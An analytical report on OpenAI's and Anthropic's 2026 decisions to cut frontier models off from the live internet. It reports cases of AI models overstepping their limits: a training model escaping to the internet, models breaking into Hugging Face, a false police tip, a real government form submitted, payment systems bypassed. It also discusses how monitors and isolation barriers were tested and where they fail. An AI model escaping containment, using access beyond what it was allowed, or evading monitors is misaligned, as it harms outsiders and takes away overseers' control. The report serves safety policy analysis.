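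On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also delaying its largest planned RL run, which was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic also paused some training, moved teams to other work and required them to meet security criteria before they went back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Axios observed that both companies were slowing down but "neither is stopping".

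On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited, unauthorised access to the internet during training. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. During the halt it published guidelines for safer RL training. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that the guidelines advise developers to attack every service a model can touch in training, including the stored copy of the web, to find weaknesses first. The guidelines do not cover models that staff or customers are already using.

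Anthropic's cutoff followed on 9 October. Until then, it had withdrawn live access only from hacking tests and some other high-risk evaluations. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had removed live access for all frontier models during training. In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI described the September incident as a way outside the "offline world" it had built for its models, so at least part of the new arrangement was already running a month before the announcement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirmed that frontier training still had no live access.

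### What is offline and what is not

The two companies drew the line in different places.

| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No live access for frontier models | Fixing or removing environments that reward models for getting round restrictions |
| Evaluation | Mostly without live access | No live access in any internal evaluation |
| Use by staff | Staff can give models wider internet access, under monitoring | Agents moving to central infrastructure with stronger isolation and more monitoring |
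| Use by customers | Products still browse the web | No change announced to web access |

OpenAI's rule is stricter for training, and Anthropic's is stricter for evaluation. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is reviewing transcripts from training and from its staff's use of agents. The company's ban on live access, however, applies to evaluations. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports the plan to move internal agents.

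Neither company has quite isolated a system that does AI research, as the first claim describes. OpenAI does use some models in sealed research environments. But once a model passes the safety review for internal use, staff can let it reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. Internal use includes engineers asking a model to repair a training program, and it has grown quickly. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold over six months. OpenAI's experience can therefore show what a model loses by training offline, but it can show much less about what a research project loses when the AI systems doing its research work offline.

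Unreleased models can also cause harm outside tests. In July, OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model that had reached the internet without permission and published results it had been told to keep private. In its November account, OpenAI accepts that the risks change when a model enters internal use. During training, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Afterwards, it relies more on the model's own alignment.

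Even in training, the isolation is incomplete. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI cut many connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It then had teams of agents look for ways out, and they found weaknesses "in almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since repaired software and tightened the network rules. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI still considers complete isolation unfeasible because some monitoring and testing depend on outside connections.

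OpenAI's public summary sounds more reassuring. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, the company said its agents had found no way out that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. Both statements can be true, because the second covers isolation and monitoring together and doesn't rule out routes that were hard to use or that the monitors would have noticed. Yet some of the remaining connections exist so that people can watch the experiments, and any such connection might also offer a way out. A company could avoid this by putting the monitoring equipment and its operators inside the barrier, but it would then need something much closer to an air gap.

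### Tasks that lead models outside

OpenAI's offline world gives agents a stored copy of the web, browsers and code tools, but they can exchange messages only with authorised agents. The benefit of this arrangement depends on what the copy contains, and its security may too.

The model that got out on 20 September had been trying to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, it began looking elsewhere after the task's search tool returned nothing useful. A missing page led to a wrong answer in the search experiments, but here the failed search also gave a capable model a reason to leave the environment.

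Anthropic had similar cases. In one, an unreleased research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. The model could not have done this without access to the real website. Search Engine Journal reports that many of Anthropic's cases began with unclear or impossible tasks.

When OpenAI's offline search lacks a page, OpenAI suggests that the customer upload the document, paste in the text, try another address or switch to live search where the workspace allows it. A model in training usually has nobody to ask. Its developer could let it report missing pages, reward it for doing so and add the pages later. Otherwise, any task that depends on a missing page is unsolvable, and a model rewarded only for answers will keep looking for one.

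### Which costs come from isolation

The "great cost and delays" that OpenAI reported in August had several causes. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the changes were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach, and it was also preparing for Astra.

| Cost at OpenAI | Reported size | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in RL training on models meant for release | Two weeks | Securing research environments and extending monitoring |
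| Delay to the largest planned RL run | Still on hold on 26 August | Checking safeguards and gathering evidence of alignment |
| Halt to training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days | Strengthening isolation |
| Attacks by OpenAI's own agents to find weaknesses | Hundreds of billions of tokens | Testing isolation |
| Monitoring | About 20% of the inference compute it covers | Monitoring |
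| Computing power for investigating the July breach | $4 million to $15 million, by outside experts' estimate | An accident |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Length not given | Meeting safety standards |

The two pauses of known length add up to 25 days. If OpenAI had made no progress in that time while a rival carried on, its lead would have shrunk by about 0.8 months, a fifth of the four-month lead used in the race formulas. The true loss was probably smaller, because the August pause applied only to some training, OpenAI continued with smaller experiments, and researchers whose runs had stopped could do other work. Some worked on security, which the company would have needed anyway.

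But individual teams may have lost more than 25 days. On 18 August, after the two-week pause, many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

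These delays came mostly from setting up isolation. A developer faces them once if the barrier holds, but again whenever a model gets through. If OpenAI had to stop for 25 days in every four months, a four-month lead would last about 20 months, the same as with a constant 20 per cent slowdown. A barrier that seldom fails could therefore be worth a good deal of extra engineering.

Testing the barrier takes computing power on an ongoing basis. The 30,000 agents in the earlier example would need a few days of nonstop writing to produce hundreds of billions of tokens. OpenAI has reserved more computing power to continue the attacks, and withstanding them is now part of the safety case used to decide whether training can go ahead. Testing should require more computing power as models become better at hacking, because the attacking agents need to be at least as good as the model they are helping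 to contain.

The 20 per cent for monitoring is a share of the inference compute that OpenAI monitors, so it does not imply a 20 per cent slowdown across the company. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights. If monitored inference used half of a company's computing power and the total stayed fixed, the company would have to cut its other work by about 9 per cent to make room for the monitors.

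Reconnecting the models would not save the money spent on monitoring either. OpenAI also monitors all internal use of its models with tools, including use that reaches the internet. A model with live access arguably needs closer monitoring, since its mistakes can hurt strangers immediately. Connected and isolated developers therefore both pay for monitoring, and only the difference between their costs belongs in *d*, the speed lost to isolation.

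The July investigation belongs among the consequences of accidents that a connected developer also risks. OpenAI's models were supposed to be isolated when they broke into Hugging Face, but a model with permission to use the internet can do similar damage, as Mythos 5 did in the British test. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra concerned whether the model met its safety standards. OpenAI says that its new safety cases and its demand for stronger evidence of alignment slow its releases. Those delays would remain even if it reconnected every training run to the internet.

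### The dispute over live access

OpenAI has said that live internet access is useful for teaching models to browse but unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". Both statements can be true if models get nearly the same practice offline. Experiments with stored and simulated search suggest that they can, at least for finding facts. But OpenAI also wants agents that book, buy and operate software, which those experiments did not test. According to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, TechCrunch noted in its report on the October decision that it remains unknown how well offline training will work compared with training on the open internet.

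OpenAI's choice is some evidence that it expects to lose little by training offline. The company sells agents that use the web, so it would suffer more than most if offline training made them clumsy. But it may have accepted a larger loss to avoid another breach, since its models had already broken into another company's systems and both it and Anthropic were under growing scrutiny.

In comments to Fortune in October, Steven Adler objected to the burden that a true air gap would place on a company acting alone. But he takes the danger seriously. He co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that develops standards for controlling AI, and in July he compared OpenAI's breach to an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not on board.

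By choosing network isolation rather than an air gap, OpenAI avoided most of the burden that Adler described, but it gave up some protection. An air gap would probably have improved security considerably, because it would have removed the outside connections in which OpenAI's own agents found weaknesses during their attacks. It would not have stopped a model from misleading staff or hiding faults in code that people later took out of the isolated system. The value of an air gap therefore depends on which of these dangers a developer fears most.

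Adler's other condition, that the company acts alone, may matter more. As in the race models, if every competitor had to move its researchers into the data centre, none would fall behind the others as a result, though all would have to hire people willing to live there.

The anonymous OpenAI security engineer who had objected to being told simply to unplug the models still considered the problem tractable, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. OpenAI's return to training after 11 days supports that judgement. The weaknesses its agents found in the meantime suggest the work will continue as long as researchers keep adding tools.

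Evaluation is harder to take offline than training. Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. Developers normally run public web-search tests on the live internet, so a score from a stored copy of the web may not be comparable with a competitor's published result. The stored version could be more accurate, since leaked answers are easier to remove from it. But Anthropic loses some ability to show customers how its models compare with competitors' models.

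Offline evaluation may also miss some faults. Anthropic learned that its models would submit real forms and get round payment systems partly because it had tested them on real websites. If a laboratory tests only on copies of websites, some behaviour may first appear when employees or customers use the model. A good copy would include forms, payment pages and badly secured servers, and would record what the model did to them. However, its designers would have to think of each of these features in advance, whereas the real web already has them.

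### Conditions for reconnecting

Both companies present the cutoff as temporary. OpenAI will keep it until improvements in its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget points out that the company has not explained what those improvements would look like. They may relate to the reasons OpenAI gave for the policy, which were the current state of alignment research, of monitoring and of the security of internet infrastructure. OpenAI can work on the first two itself, but the third depends largely on whether hospitals, universities and software companies repair their systems, so it might have to wait for others before it could reconnect safely. It has helped a little by contributing repairs to widely used open-source software.

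Anthropic's condition is somewhat clearer. Its cutoff lasts until the company has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch behaviour like that in the cases it reported. This specifies what to measure, but not the acceptable failure rate or how long the trial should last.

Anthropic has tested its new blocking tools against the reported cases, and the tools stopped all of them. It kept the cutoff anyway, which was reasonable. If a tool stops all of *n* independent attempts, one can be 95 per cent confident only that its true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. That limit is 26 per cent for ten attempts and about 1 per cent for 300. Even these limits are too low when engineers have designed the tool with the same cases in mind, because a model may next try a completely different method.

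Detection needs to be fast as well as accurate. One of Anthropic's models sent the false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police had flagged the message as spam, so it did little harm, but the department called the delay unacceptable. OpenAI's system flagged the September incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

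OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of receiving the order. When it replayed the July breach with its new monitors, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to stop them. A faster attack might leave very little time, and the 35 seconds start only when someone or something gives the order.

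If monitoring becomes this good, it could replace some isolation and allow a developer to reconnect its AI system without accepting much more risk. But the people who decide whether it is good enough work for the company that would benefit from reconnecting. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have not verified all the repairs OpenAI made after the September incident. An independent team could repeat the attacks and publish how often the AI system got out, which would give the phrase "justify broader internet access" a definite meaning.

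Without a published standard, a decision to reconnect will be difficult to interpret. If OpenAI restored live access next spring, it might do so because it had solved the safety problem or because a competitor had pulled ahead. Only the second reason would support the claim that a leader must eventually connect its system. A company under competitive pressure would also have a strong incentive to describe its safeguards as sufficient.

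### Seven weeks without live access

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October and published its account of safeguards 48 days later. If isolation slowed its work by a fifth, it would have lost less than ten days in that time, and if by 5 per cent, about two and a half days. Companies often move a release by more than that for a launch event, so nobody could detect the loss this early from release dates or a capability ranking.

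Most of the work on models released in the autumn also happened before the cutoff. A developer trains a model, tests it and fixes the problems it finds before selling it. The first OpenAI model to do all its RL training in the offline world may take months to reach customers, who will compare it with models from competitors that have had better or worse luck with their own experiments.

If OpenAI later fell behind, the lack of live internet access might not be the main reason. The company is also monitoring more of its work, demanding more evidence of alignment and holding back models, and any of these could slow it more. If OpenAI stayed ahead, it might be because isolation is only a small disadvantage, because staff still use connected models for research, or because OpenAI had more chips.

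The comparison also depends on whether Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers keep live access. Google has had its own incidents, according to Engadget, so it has a similar reason to restrict its models. A gap might eventually appear in the rankings between OpenAI and developers that kept live access, but if they all cut it off, the rankings would be little help in measuring the disadvantage of doing so.

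OpenAI could get a better answer by training one copy of a small model in the offline world and another on the live web, then testing both on current websites. Academic researchers have already done this for search. OpenAI could extend the test to bookings, purchases and software, where a stored copy of the web is most likely to be inadequate. A small model would put outsiders at much less risk than Astra would.
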